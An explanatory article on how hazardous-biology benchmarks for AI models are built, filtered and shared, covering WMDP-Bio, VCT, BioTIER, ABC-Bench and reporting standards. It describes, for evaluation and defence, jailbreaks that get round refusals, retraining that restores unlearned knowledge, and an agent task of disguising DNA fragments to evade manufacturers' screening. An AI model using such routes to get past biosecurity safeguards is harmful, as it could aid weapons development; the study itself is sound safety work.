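# Restricted and Hazard-Filtered Benchmarks of AI Biological Knowledge

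## Why benchmarks of hazardous biology are hard to check

Benchmarks of hazardous biology are sets of questions that test how much a language model knows that is relevant to biological weapons. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies test their new models for dangerous knowledge, and the results affect how they release them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after testing in 2025. Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold, but it could not rule this out.

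A good deal of the evidence behind such decisions consists of scores on questions that almost nobody outside the company can read.

### What a benchmark score is

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, defines a benchmark as a test dataset and a scoring method that people take to represent some task and use to compare the capabilities or risks of models. This definition fits most uses of the word. People who test a model for bioweapons knowledge want to know what someone could do with its help, and they take its score on a quiz to represent that.

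The simplest format is a multiple-choice question with four options, one of them correct. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose biology part, WMDP-Bio, is a public set of 1,273 questions. The model is shown each question with its options lettered A to D, and it assigns every possible next piece of text a number for how well it fits. Whichever of the four letters gets the highest number counts as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

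Because the model always gives an answer, one with no relevant knowledge will still be right about one time in four, so the chance score on a four-choice test is 25%. If a model has the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Yi-34B, an openly available model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 75.3% on WMDP-Bio, so by this formula it had the answers to about two thirds of the questions. This estimate is crude, since a model may be able to rule out two options and choose between the others, but it is a better guide than reading 75% as three quarters of the knowledge.

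The score expected from random guessing depends on the question format. If a model must pick out every true statement from a list of five, there are 31 possible non-empty selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. A score of 40% is far above chance on such a test, but not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test.

### Dual use

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. For example, gene therapy depends on viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists have modified to carry genes into cells. But Li and colleagues consider research on these vectors an emerging area of risk, and think that spreading the details widely could do harm while bringing the general public little benefit.

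Test writers cannot cleanly separate dangerous questions from the rest. A question about why a virus culture failed is reasonable to ask a vaccine researcher, but the answer would also help someone with worse intentions. A high score may reflect only a good general knowledge of virology. Whether it shows a dangerous capability depends on which questions the test contains, so no one can judge that without seeing them.

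### The verifiability problem

The verifiability problem is that when a developer reports a score on hidden questions, readers cannot judge whether the questions are clearly worded and have a correct answer key, whether they are hard, or whether they have much to do with causing harm.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a clear example in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which includes results on a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" from the consultancy Deloitte. The report says that the questions concern biological weapons and particular steps toward one, but not whether they test recall of facts or the planning of a procedure, or whether a broad summary would score as well as a detailed technical answer. The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. If each question is marked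 right or wrong and a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, compared with under three for a set of 1,273 questions.

Reed and colleagues compared three such reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a published standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed then available. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. None contained an example question. The comparison covers only a few models from one season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting fuller over time, so the count may make the industry's current reporting look better or worse than it is.

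Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a restricted set of questions on troubleshooting virology lab work. OpenAI had used a format with a single correct choice. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a difference the first result didn't show. Similarly, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found the model ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although on VCT the experts had faced the harder format.

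Safety is no doubt part of the reason developers withhold these details, but Ho and Berg (2025) question whether it is the full reason. Their analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, discusses a trial in which Anthropic measured how far Claude helped people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its danger threshold at five times that, or 125%, but its report did not state whether scores could exceed 100%. Knowing the range of the scale seems unlikely to help an attacker. Ho and Berg also note that developers have some incentive to test lightly or report little, because finding a dangerous capability creates extra safety work for them. They accuse no company of doing so and judged Anthropic's decision to add safeguards largely justified, but they object that outsiders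 have to take the results on trust.

### Why developers do not simply publish the questions

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term information hazard for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A recipe that does not work is therefore not an information hazard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied, lists as hazards detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on accomplishing critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the details are not widely known. A good test of dangerous knowledge will tend to contain such information, along with an answer key that experts have checked. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers who publish a study of AI assistance with weapons may inadvertently breach national security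 laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Developers gather much of that data from the web, so a question set posted there with its answer key may well end up in it. The model can then choose the right answers without knowing the biology. By the formula above, a model that knew no biology but had memorised the answers to 40% of a four-choice test would score about 55%.

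### Restricted access and filtered publication

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that each report include one sample question, with the dangerous parts redacted if necessary. A sample they wrote omits the pathogen, the trait and every step of the answer, but still shows that the test requires a written laboratory protocol, that the steps of a good answer run to about 600 words, and that the question is moderately difficult. Publishing one question also carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. For material that must stay secret, they propose that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers would then be trusting a body with less at stake than the developer, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't check anything themselves.

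Two larger remedies apply to the question set as a whole. The first is for its makers to share it only with people or organisations they approve. A set shared this way is called a gated benchmark, and VCT is the main biological example. Gating allows the questions to stay close to the real danger, and it lets researchers other than the developer test many models. People without approval still cannot check the questions themselves, but they can rely on several approved groups instead of one company. How much this reassures them depends on who is approved and how independent they are.

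The alternative is a hazard-filtered public proxy, a question set published without its hazardous items and used as a stand-in for knowledge that nobody can test in the open. The best-known one is WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues built it because they thought that private tests, each covering a few particular routes to harm, were holding back research on measuring and reducing the danger. Any researcher can inspect each question in a public set, dispute an answer and rerun the test. But the filter removes the questions closest to harm, and publication exposes the remaining ones to contamination.

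Publishing a benchmark also doesn't settle what a good or bad score would mean. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build AI safety benchmarks. They often had no feedback on how others used their work, and they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety testing. One interviewee saw no clear consequences for a product that scored badly. Another feared that such tests give model developers a false sense of safety. The interviews covered safety benchmarks of every kind, so they don't establish that biological benchmarks have these problems, but they are a reason not to assume that the meaning of a published score is clear.

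### Level, ranking and change

A proxy is useful to the extent that scores on it predict the quantity it stands in for. That quantity may be the score on a restricted set or uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. But "predict" can mean several things, and a proxy may do well in one sense and badly in another.

In a harmless example with invented numbers, a bakery has a secret exam on its own recipes and publishes a quiz on ordinary baking. Both use four-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25%. The bakery's engineers give both tests to three language models, then alter model A to try to remove its knowledge of baking. Removing a chosen body of knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning.

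| Model | Public quiz | Secret exam |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% |
| B | 80% | 58% |
| C | 70% | 31% |
| A, after the alteration | 30% | 57% |

Tracking of level means that the exam score can be estimated from the quiz score alone. The quiz does this poorly here, because a ten-point rise on it corresponds to a rise of four points on the exam between models A and B but 27 points between B and C. A new model that scores 75% on the quiz might therefore get half the recipes right or almost none. A company needs this kind of tracking if it has promised to add safeguards once a model passes a fixed exam score.

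Tracking the ranking is a weaker requirement than tracking the scores. The quiz and the exam both rank the three models in the order A, B, C. That is enough for someone who wants to pick the most knowledgeable model and has time to examine only one closely, and it would still be enough if every exam score were 20 points lower.

Tracking of change concerns what happens when someone alters a model. A's quiz score falls from 90% to 30%, which suggests that almost everything was removed. But its exam score falls by only five points, and most of the bakery's secrets are still in the model. If the engineers had looked only at the quiz, they would have badly overestimated the removal, even though the quiz had ranked the original models correctly. If the exam score had instead dropped to 28%, the quiz would have been a good guide to the removal but still a poor guide to the level.

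## How WMDP-Bio was filtered for public release

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built WMDP with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and released it in March 2024. The first version had 4,157 questions, 1,520 on biology and the rest on cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues describe a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners, and put the cost at over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. At least four of the paper's authors worked at SecureBio, so the best-known public set and the main restricted one, VCT, come partly from the same organisation.

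### Why the authors wanted a public set

Li and colleagues argue that because private tests were narrow, a low score gave little reassurance about the routes to a weapon that the tests left out. A large public set could cover more of those routes. They suggest it could also act as a first screen, with a score above some threshold triggering fuller testing in which biosecurity experts probe the model by hand.

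Li and colleagues also wanted to give researchers a public way to measure unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, because none existed. Developers mostly protect their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Developers can also leave hazardous texts out of the training data, but a customer allowed to train the model further can put the knowledge back. Unlearning can be done after any such training, just before the company serves the model, so that no hazardous knowledge remains for a jailbreak to elicit. This argument applies only to models that a company keeps on its own servers. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity texts, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered, and anyone who can download an unlearned model can retrain it in the same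 way.

The interest in unlearning shaped the choice of questions. Because deleting knowledge of biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users, the questions mainly cover offensive knowledge. The WMDP Benchmark argues that developers could delete some offensive biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, with little harm to defenders. But offensive knowledge is hard to remove on its own. After the WMDP topics were unlearned from Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, its score on a standard college biology test barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but its score on a standard virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. The paper attributes this drop to imprecise unlearning methods. Dangerous and ordinary virology may also depend on much of the same knowledge, in which case no method could fully separate them.

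### From threat models to questions

The WMDP Benchmark starts from threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where an AI system could help. For biology, it identifies two broad dangers. AI might give more people access to existing threats by lowering the skill required, or it might open up new areas of biology by producing new knowledge and speeding up computer modelling. The benchmark concentrates on agents that spread between people and could cause a pandemic, with some questions on lethal agents that do not spread, such as anthrax. The stated reason is that advances in bioengineering are making transmissible agents easier to obtain or modify, and most of the new risk is expected to come from them.

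The WMDP paper then divides the route to a bioweapon into stages, which it calls a risk chain. The chain starts with ideation, followed by a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning that the attacker repeats until the agent is ready for release.

| Stage | What it involves | Topics in WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Planning an attack | Past weapons programmes and attacks; published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent; viral vectors |
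| Design | Obtaining the blueprint of an agent, such as its genetic sequence | None named |
| Build | Protocols, materials and equipment for making the agent | Methods for reconstructing viruses; ways of getting access to pathogens |
| Test and learn | Measuring the agent's properties and revising the design | Laboratory tests of particular properties of viruses |
| Release | Spreading the agent | Only what the history of past attacks covers |

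Li and colleagues aimed to cover every stage, but two rows of the table contain little. They name no topic for the design stage, and for the release stage they deliberately included only the historical material because they judged further detail on spreading a pandemic pathogen too sensitive. They also note that a public benchmark cannot even list every area of dual-use biology, so there may be other omissions that nobody outside the project can identify.

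WMDP's developers consulted outside biosecurity experts on which areas to include, and chose those where they thought open publication would add little risk. They say that a low-skilled person can readily find much of the material on building online. This makes the questions safer to publish but a less direct measure of danger, since a model that knows only what is easy to find gives an attacker little that a search engine would not. The questions are still useful if models that know the easy material also tend to know the hard material, which is what calling the set a proxy assumes.

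Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover what an attacker might need to know while developing a weapon. They worked at least partly from papers in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. One sample question asks which of four mutations often arises when a particular virus adapts to growth in the laboratory. A person without specialist training would have to guess, but a model trained on the right paper could recall the answer.

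At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Requiring different organisations makes sense because colleagues often share habits and gaps in their knowledge. Li and colleagues do not report how many questions the checkers rejected or corrected, so it is hard to know how strict the check was.

The number of questions on each topic matters too, since the score is a plain percentage. In the first version, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions were on viral vectors, 281 on research on enhancing pathogens, 240 on other dual-use virology and 152 on access to pathogens. The remaining 502 covered past weapons and attacks and the reconstruction of viruses. Knowledge of viral vectors therefore counted for more than twice as much as knowledge of access to pathogens. Nothing in the threat model implies that knowledge of viral vectors is twice as dangerous, and a different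 mix of the same questions could change how models rank.

Li and colleagues also address an objection to testing knowledge at all, that the hard part of making a bioweapon is getting materials and equipment. They answer that laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories may make this easier in future, and that some knowledge helps directly with it. They add that even if the obstacles remain, knowledge of more dangerous agents can raise the expected harm, which is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attacker learns about an agent that would do ten times the damage, the expected harm is ten times as great, provided the probability stays the same. This is a reasonable first approximation, but the more damaging agent may also be harder to make. And if the materials are out of reach, the probability is close to zero and the extra knowledge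 makes almost no difference.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Yellow is specialised knowledge, such as expert virology, that is close to a recipe for a weapon but is not one. Red is weapon-relevant knowledge, such as instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. WMDP consists of yellow questions, which serve as a proxy for red knowledge. They hope that scores on these questions indicate how much red knowledge a model has, and that removing a model's yellow knowledge will also remove the red while leaving the green intact.

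A yellow question can be close to red knowledge as a precursor, a neighbour or a component. Suppose that the bakery with the secret exam guards one recipe above all others, for a sourdough croissant. Its public quiz must not give the recipe away, but it can include these questions:

- **Precursor:** how to keep a sourdough starter alive, which a baker must know before beginning the recipe.
- **Neighbour:** how to make a sourdough brioche from a published recipe, which is similar to the secret one.
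- **Component:** how to fold butter into dough in thin layers, which is one step of the secret recipe.

These relations support different conclusions. Ignorance of a precursor is good evidence that someone can't do the whole task. Knowledge of a neighboring topic is much weaker evidence that they can, because plenty of people have it without ever having seen the hazardous information. Someone who knows every component may still not know the quantities or the order of the steps.

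Li and colleagues argue that research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, so unlearning the research will also remove a large part of the knowledge of development. This is plausible if the model works out the later steps from the earlier ones, but less plausible if it has stored both separately. A person usually learns the precursor knowledge first, whereas a model might have memorised the hazardous knowledge from a leaked document without learning much of the precursor.

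*The WMDP Benchmark* uses a biology example for precursors, but its example for neighbours comes from chemistry, where the questions collected were close to the boundary of what is sensitive. Its example for components is the parts of a cyberweapon. The paper does not report how many biology questions belong to each type. The mix affects how to read a score, since a set made up mostly of neighbours would be a weaker guide to dangerous capability than one made up mostly of precursors.

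### How the reviewers removed questions

The authors separately reviewed the questions for sensitive information, in addition to the quality check described above, which tested whether questions were sound. Domain experts first flagged any question they considered sensitive based on their own understanding of the risks, and the authors immediately excluded every flagged question. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so for those two subjects the authors added a step they call cross-checking, in which two more domain experts judged whether each question was sensitive.

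Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with United States export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technical information to other countries as well as the shipping of goods. The assessment covered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which deal with military items, and the Export Administration Regulations, which deal mainly with dual-use items. It was a check on legality, and information that is legal to publish can still be hazardous.

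The WMDP Benchmark removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, about 7% of the total, and published the other 1,520. It kept the removed questions private and used them in an experiment, in which two models scored about as well on them as on the public questions. Anyone can download the published questions, and the only barrier is a password on some copies.

The first round used a cautious rule in which a single objection was enough to exclude a question. Li and colleagues do not say whether the cross-check also required only one expert to object or required both, which could make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each expert recognises a sensitive question 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time, and that the two judge independently. If one objection is enough, they catch 96% of the sensitive questions but also exclude 19% of the harmless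 ones. If both must object, those figures fall to 64% and 1%. Real experts are unlikely to be fully independent, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so a second reviewer probably helps less than these figures suggest.

### The revision of April 2024

The review screened for questions that were too dangerous to publish, but there was apparently no equally strict check for questions that were not dangerous enough to belong in the set. On 23 April 2024, seven weeks after the release, Li and colleagues announced that they had removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pointing out the problem. They also removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and fixed formatting errors.

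| Subject | First version | Revised version | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

Biology lost 16% of its questions, twice as many as the reviewers had removed for being too sensitive. Every question had supposedly been checked by two experts, and the biology questions had also been reviewed for sensitive information. The number removed suggests that the experts defined dual use rather loosely, or at least differently from the people at the two companies. The episode is also a good argument for publishing, since it took outsiders to point out the problem.

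The effect on scores seems to have been modest. Yi-34B scored 76.3% on the first version of the biology set and 75.3% on the revised version. These scores imply that it answered about 81% of the removed questions correctly, so they were slightly easier for it than the rest, as one would expect if they were closer to general biology. This estimate covers only one model and is rough, because repairs to the formatting may have changed some of its answers to the remaining questions.

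Li and colleagues reported the smaller total in the version of their paper that appeared at a machine-learning conference that July. The Center for AI Safety's download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, says the question set was last updated on 27 April 2024. Researchers still use it. For example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, tests its method on about 1,270 biology questions. The March 2024 scores include 247 biology questions that later scores leave out, so anyone comparing results has to check which version they come from.

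### What remains uncertain about the filter

The reviewers judged sensitivity by their own risk models, and Li and colleagues did not publish criteria for individual questions or report how often the reviewers disagreed. Two biosecurity experts might reasonably disagree about a question on viral vectors, one thinking of gene therapy and the other of misuse. If such disagreements were common, another panel would have produced a noticeably different benchmark from the same pool. They could have published the rate of agreement and a general description of what counted as sensitive without revealing any withheld question.

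Reviewing questions one by one also cannot settle whether the whole set is safe, because questions that are each harmless may together reveal which topics experts worry about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark could "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and offer the review as a way to reduce that risk. The review probably does reduce it by removing the most revealing questions, but the list of topics remains. Leaving out whole topics, as they did for release, addresses the problem more directly.

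The greatest difficulty for measurement is the loss of the questions closest to harm. Without them, WMDP-Bio could fail to distinguish between two models that know the same specialised virology but differ in how much weapon-relevant detail they know. The 122 withheld questions offer only a partial check, because they come from topics that the developers had already decided to write about. For the topics left out at the start, there may be no questions, public or private.

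## How restricted biology benchmarks are shared

Li and colleagues did not share the biology questions that their reviewers had removed. Other developers of restricted benchmarks share their questions under conditions that determine who can check a score.

The best-documented of these tests come from SecureBio, a non-profit that also helped build WMDP. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), two of its directors, write in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the previous year, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their model reports or risk frameworks. SecureBio's terms for sharing its tests therefore affect what the public can learn about the models of at least five companies.

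### The sets and their terms

According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of VCT, SecureBio made the test with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions from their own specialties.

Mueller and Donoughe also name three non-public tests: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World Class Bio. They write only that each covers a different part of the biological skills that matter for misuse, and they don't give the size of any of the tests.

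*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In its three tasks, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, writes a program for a laboratory robot to join them, and tries to disguise fragments so that they pass the checks DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders.

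*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge by measuring whether it refuses requests. Its 542 prompts are sorted into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the topics most likely to lead to a catastrophe, and the second has 149 on risky research with legitimate uses. Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse prompts in both sets from general users. They think it should always answer the remaining 144, which concern ordinary biology or harmless facts about risky topics. They score only whether the model provides the requested content, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts against it as much as a right one.

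| Set | What it tests | Size | Who may have it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology laboratory work | 322 questions | Organisations that SecureBio approves | A paper on the test, experts' scores, models' scores |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World Class Bio | Other biological skills relevant to misuse | Not given | No separate terms given; SecureBio licenses tests to AI developers | Models' scores |
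| ABC-Bench | Computer-based steps in assembling DNA | Three tasks, each with up to 10 variants | AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers who write to SecureBio | Two of the three prompts, scoring criteria, experts' scores, models' scores |
| BioTIER | Refusal of dangerous requests and willingness to answer harmless ones | 542 prompts | Organisations with a track record in AI safety research; AI developers testing unreleased models | The classification of risks, example prompts, models' refusal rates |

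The invitation to write in about ABC-Bench, in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, is the broadest of the four. The fullest statement of VCT's terms is probably an FAQ that SecureBio wrote for scientists who supplied questions for one of its laboratory tests. The FAQ does not name the test, but it describes difficult, partly visual questions on practical laboratory problems, which fits VCT.

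SecureBio told these scientists that the test would not be open access. It reserved the right to publish only some of the questions or none, or to grant access on terms set case by case. It named government agencies and non-governmental organisations as its main audience, and promised to keep the data away from AI developers.

That separation has since loosened. OpenAI reported results on an early version of VCT in spring 2025, and Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio now licenses tests to several leading developers. Governments are gaining access too. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract from the European Commission, and the consortium's work includes building VCT into the Commission's framework for assessing AI models.

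The remaining separation depends on rules for companies. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. When SecureBio runs a private test for a company, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so that the company cannot work on particular questions. OpenAI scored the early version of VCT in a format that SecureBio does not recommend, which suggests that OpenAI ran the test itself and had the answers. The rule on withholding answers may be newer than that test, or it may not cover licensed copies.

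### One request, step by step

A request is easiest to follow for a related dataset, the forget corpora of WMDP-Bio. These are collections of biology papers that researchers use for unlearning, before they test the altered model on the WMDP-Bio questions. The questions are public, but the papers come through an online form that SecureBio runs. A request proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher enters a name, an email address and all institutional affiliations, or "N/A" for none.
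2. The researcher lists every collaborator who wants access or may have it, with their affiliations. An academic must include the principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for the research.
3. By making the request, the researcher agrees not to pass the data to anyone outside that list without explicit permission.
4. SecureBio sends the data. A researcher who has received nothing within 24 hours emails a named member of staff.

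The main safeguard is the list of collaborators, which ties each copy to a few named people and makes a senior scientist answerable for a student's request. But people with no institution can apply, and the first page of the form has no question about the purpose of the research or how the researcher will store the papers. Replying within a day also leaves little time for checking. The form probably works well against casual sharing of the collection on the web, but much less well against a determined person with a plausible story.

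That may be enough for this material. The WMDP questions came at least partly from papers in a public index, and if the corpora did too, an attacker could find each paper without help. The hazard would then lie mostly in the selection, because an expert has already picked the relevant papers out of millions.

SecureBio was still sharing the corpora only by request in November 2025, so they stayed restricted for at least a year and a half after the questions came out. Any researcher can use the questions to measure how much knowledge a model has lost, but anyone who wants to repeat a published unlearning experiment with the same papers must request them.

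### BioTIER's stricter terms

Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER on "reasonable request" to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. This excludes unaffiliated people, who can ask for the forget corpora. The stricter terms make sense because BioTIER's most dangerous set includes prompts about obtaining live high-risk pathogens.

The same terms cover the 144 prompts that every model should answer. These prompts are harmless, so preventing misuse cannot be the reason for withholding them, but preventing contamination could be.

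Marshall and colleagues do not define a reasonable request or a track record, and requiring a track record excludes some of the people with most reason to check their work. For example, they place general methods of virus engineering in the middle set, which they would reserve for verified scientists. Working virologists are best able to judge whether a particular prompt belongs there, and they lose a useful tool if it is wrongly included, but few of them have a track record in AI safety. Fifteen specialists with PhDs in relevant fields wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, so virologists' views did enter the process. But outside virologists cannot easily dispute the result.

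The developers also kept a held-out set, which lets them detect whether a company has trained its model on the prompts it received. For example, if a model refuses 95% of the dangerous prompts in the shared set but only 60% of those in an equally difficult held-out set, the most likely explanation is that it has learned the shared prompts rather than learned to refuse dangerous prompts in general. SecureBio regularly runs the same comparison for its other tests. The method works only if nobody outside has the held-out questions, so even approved researchers have to trust that the two sets are equally difficult.

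Marshall and colleagues also withheld the name of one theme, which they call CA-1. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt in it, and it accounted for over 40% of the failures of the four strictest models. An attacker who knew the name would know which dangerous topic almost any chatbot will discuss. Readers can see that the safeguards have a large gap, but not what it concerns. The information hazard here comes from the test result, and the prompts themselves could be quite ordinary.

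### What an outsider can check

Readers can learn a good deal about a score from the published methods, even without the questions. Liu and colleagues print the prompts for two of the three ABC-Bench tasks and omit the one for disguising DNA. A reader with a DNA sequence could run something close to the fragment-design task. The paper also describes the human experts in enough detail to help readers interpret its main finding, that every model tested beat the median expert.

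The experts had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology, and at least two years of programming. They received $200 per task, could spend up to five hours on each, and worked 175 hours altogether. On fragment design, twelve of them averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.12, so the average for a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

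Liu and colleagues also explain that the experts had to solve the task by writing a program, although a biologist would more naturally use a dedicated design tool. This probably lowered the experts' scores, but they also worked from an earlier version of the prompt with more hints than the models received, which may have raised them. A sceptic can use all of this to argue, without seeing the hidden prompt, that the benchmark exaggerates the models' lead.

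SecureBio's public dashboard lets outsiders compare a developer's reported score with SecureBio's own. SecureBio says the dashboard shows all its scores for AI models, covering nine companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures. Every model goes through the same procedure with the same settings, so a gap between the two scores is a reason to ask how the developer ran the test. Such gaps can be large, as when o3 scored 59% and 44% on different versions and formats of VCT.

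The dashboard also covers safeguards, for which repeated testing matters as much as independent testing. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again in July, by which time the refusal rates of three had changed by between 12 and 28 percentage points. Companies can change the filters around a model without releasing a new model, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

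SecureBio publishes its own reports on some of the models it tests before release. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives the dates of access, 2 to 9 April 2026, and notes that the filters on biological content were off throughout. The filter setting matters because a model can score badly with filters on just by refusing to answer. SecureBio's rules require it to state which configurations it had access to and to report publicly if the access was insufficient.

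Outsiders reading a developer's own report depend on what the company chooses to disclose. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what such a report should contain. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, covers much of the same ground in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The report divides information into a tier for the public, a tier for trusted networks such as government agencies and known researchers, and a tier for private disclosure to those who need it.

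| Detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Public, redacted if necessary | Public, redacted if necessary |
| Threat the test concerns | Public explanation | Full version for trusted networks only |
| Test methods | Number and type of questions, scoring and quality checks, all public | Outline public; detail for trusted networks |
| Human comparison | Public, including how the testers recruited people | Participants' profile and scores public |
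| Methods for getting the model's best performance | Public, in sufficient detail | Outline for trusted networks |
| Results that would overturn the conclusion | Public | Not listed |
| Private question set | Not required | Developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need it |

The two agree on the example question and largely on the human comparison. They differ most on methods for getting the best performance out of a model, such as giving it extra tools or further training. Readers need this information to interpret a low score, which may only reflect poor instructions, but it could also help someone get dangerous answers. The Forum notes that many experts favoured publishing it, but there was not enough agreement to put it in the public tier.

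Under STREAM, developers should also report what result would show their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing. Without such a statement, a company can explain away almost any score. But a report could meet every item in STREAM and still describe a poor test, because McCaslin and colleagues address only the quality of reporting.

The Forum also makes the release of several public-tier items, including the names of the models and the main findings, depend on the results. If a test reveals a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the Forum advises against naming the model until the developer has fixed the problem, unless the model is already public. It suggests that a vulnerability might also become shareable after a set time, such as 12 months. The reasoning is the same as for BioTIER's unnamed theme, and it is sound, but it means that readers learn least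 about the most worrying results. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Such claims give attackers little to work with, and they are the ones outsiders most need to test.

### What outsiders take on trust

People without access have to trust that the hidden questions are good and that companies obey the ban on training on them. SecureBio marks its files with canary strings, unique markers that make leaked text easier to trace, and looks for questions that have become public. These measures can catch a leak but cannot rule one out.

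Readers also rely on SecureBio's judgement about what to leave out of its reports. SecureBio treats material as an information hazard if it falls within the BioTIER refusal set, or after consulting academics, governments and civil society. Developers see the reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. They have no authority to hide poor results, and SecureBio promises to say whether any omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but it is more useful than an unexplained omission.

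Financial conflicts of interest are harder to assess. SecureBio's rules on them are fairly strict on paper. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work.

SecureBio's links with developers go beyond payment for single assessments. Mueller and Donoughe report licences to several developers and grants from what they call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio has also supplied companies with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that several AI firms helped pay to develop BioTIER, but do not name them. They add that funders had no part in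 the taxonomy, prompts, analysis or writing, and did not see the manuscript before submission.

BioTIER ranks models from ten companies, but readers cannot tell whether any of the ten helped fund it. Nothing suggests that the funding changed the ranking, and the funders' exclusion from the work is a real safeguard. Naming them would still be an easy improvement, since their names pose little information hazard. The rule against payment that depends on results stops a company from buying a good score, but a test maker that hopes for another licence, or early access to the next model, may still prefer not to upset its clients.

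Other income makes SecureBio less dependent on them. Mueller and Donoughe list a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) lists a separate 2025 grant of $18,550 for the dashboard, which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended.

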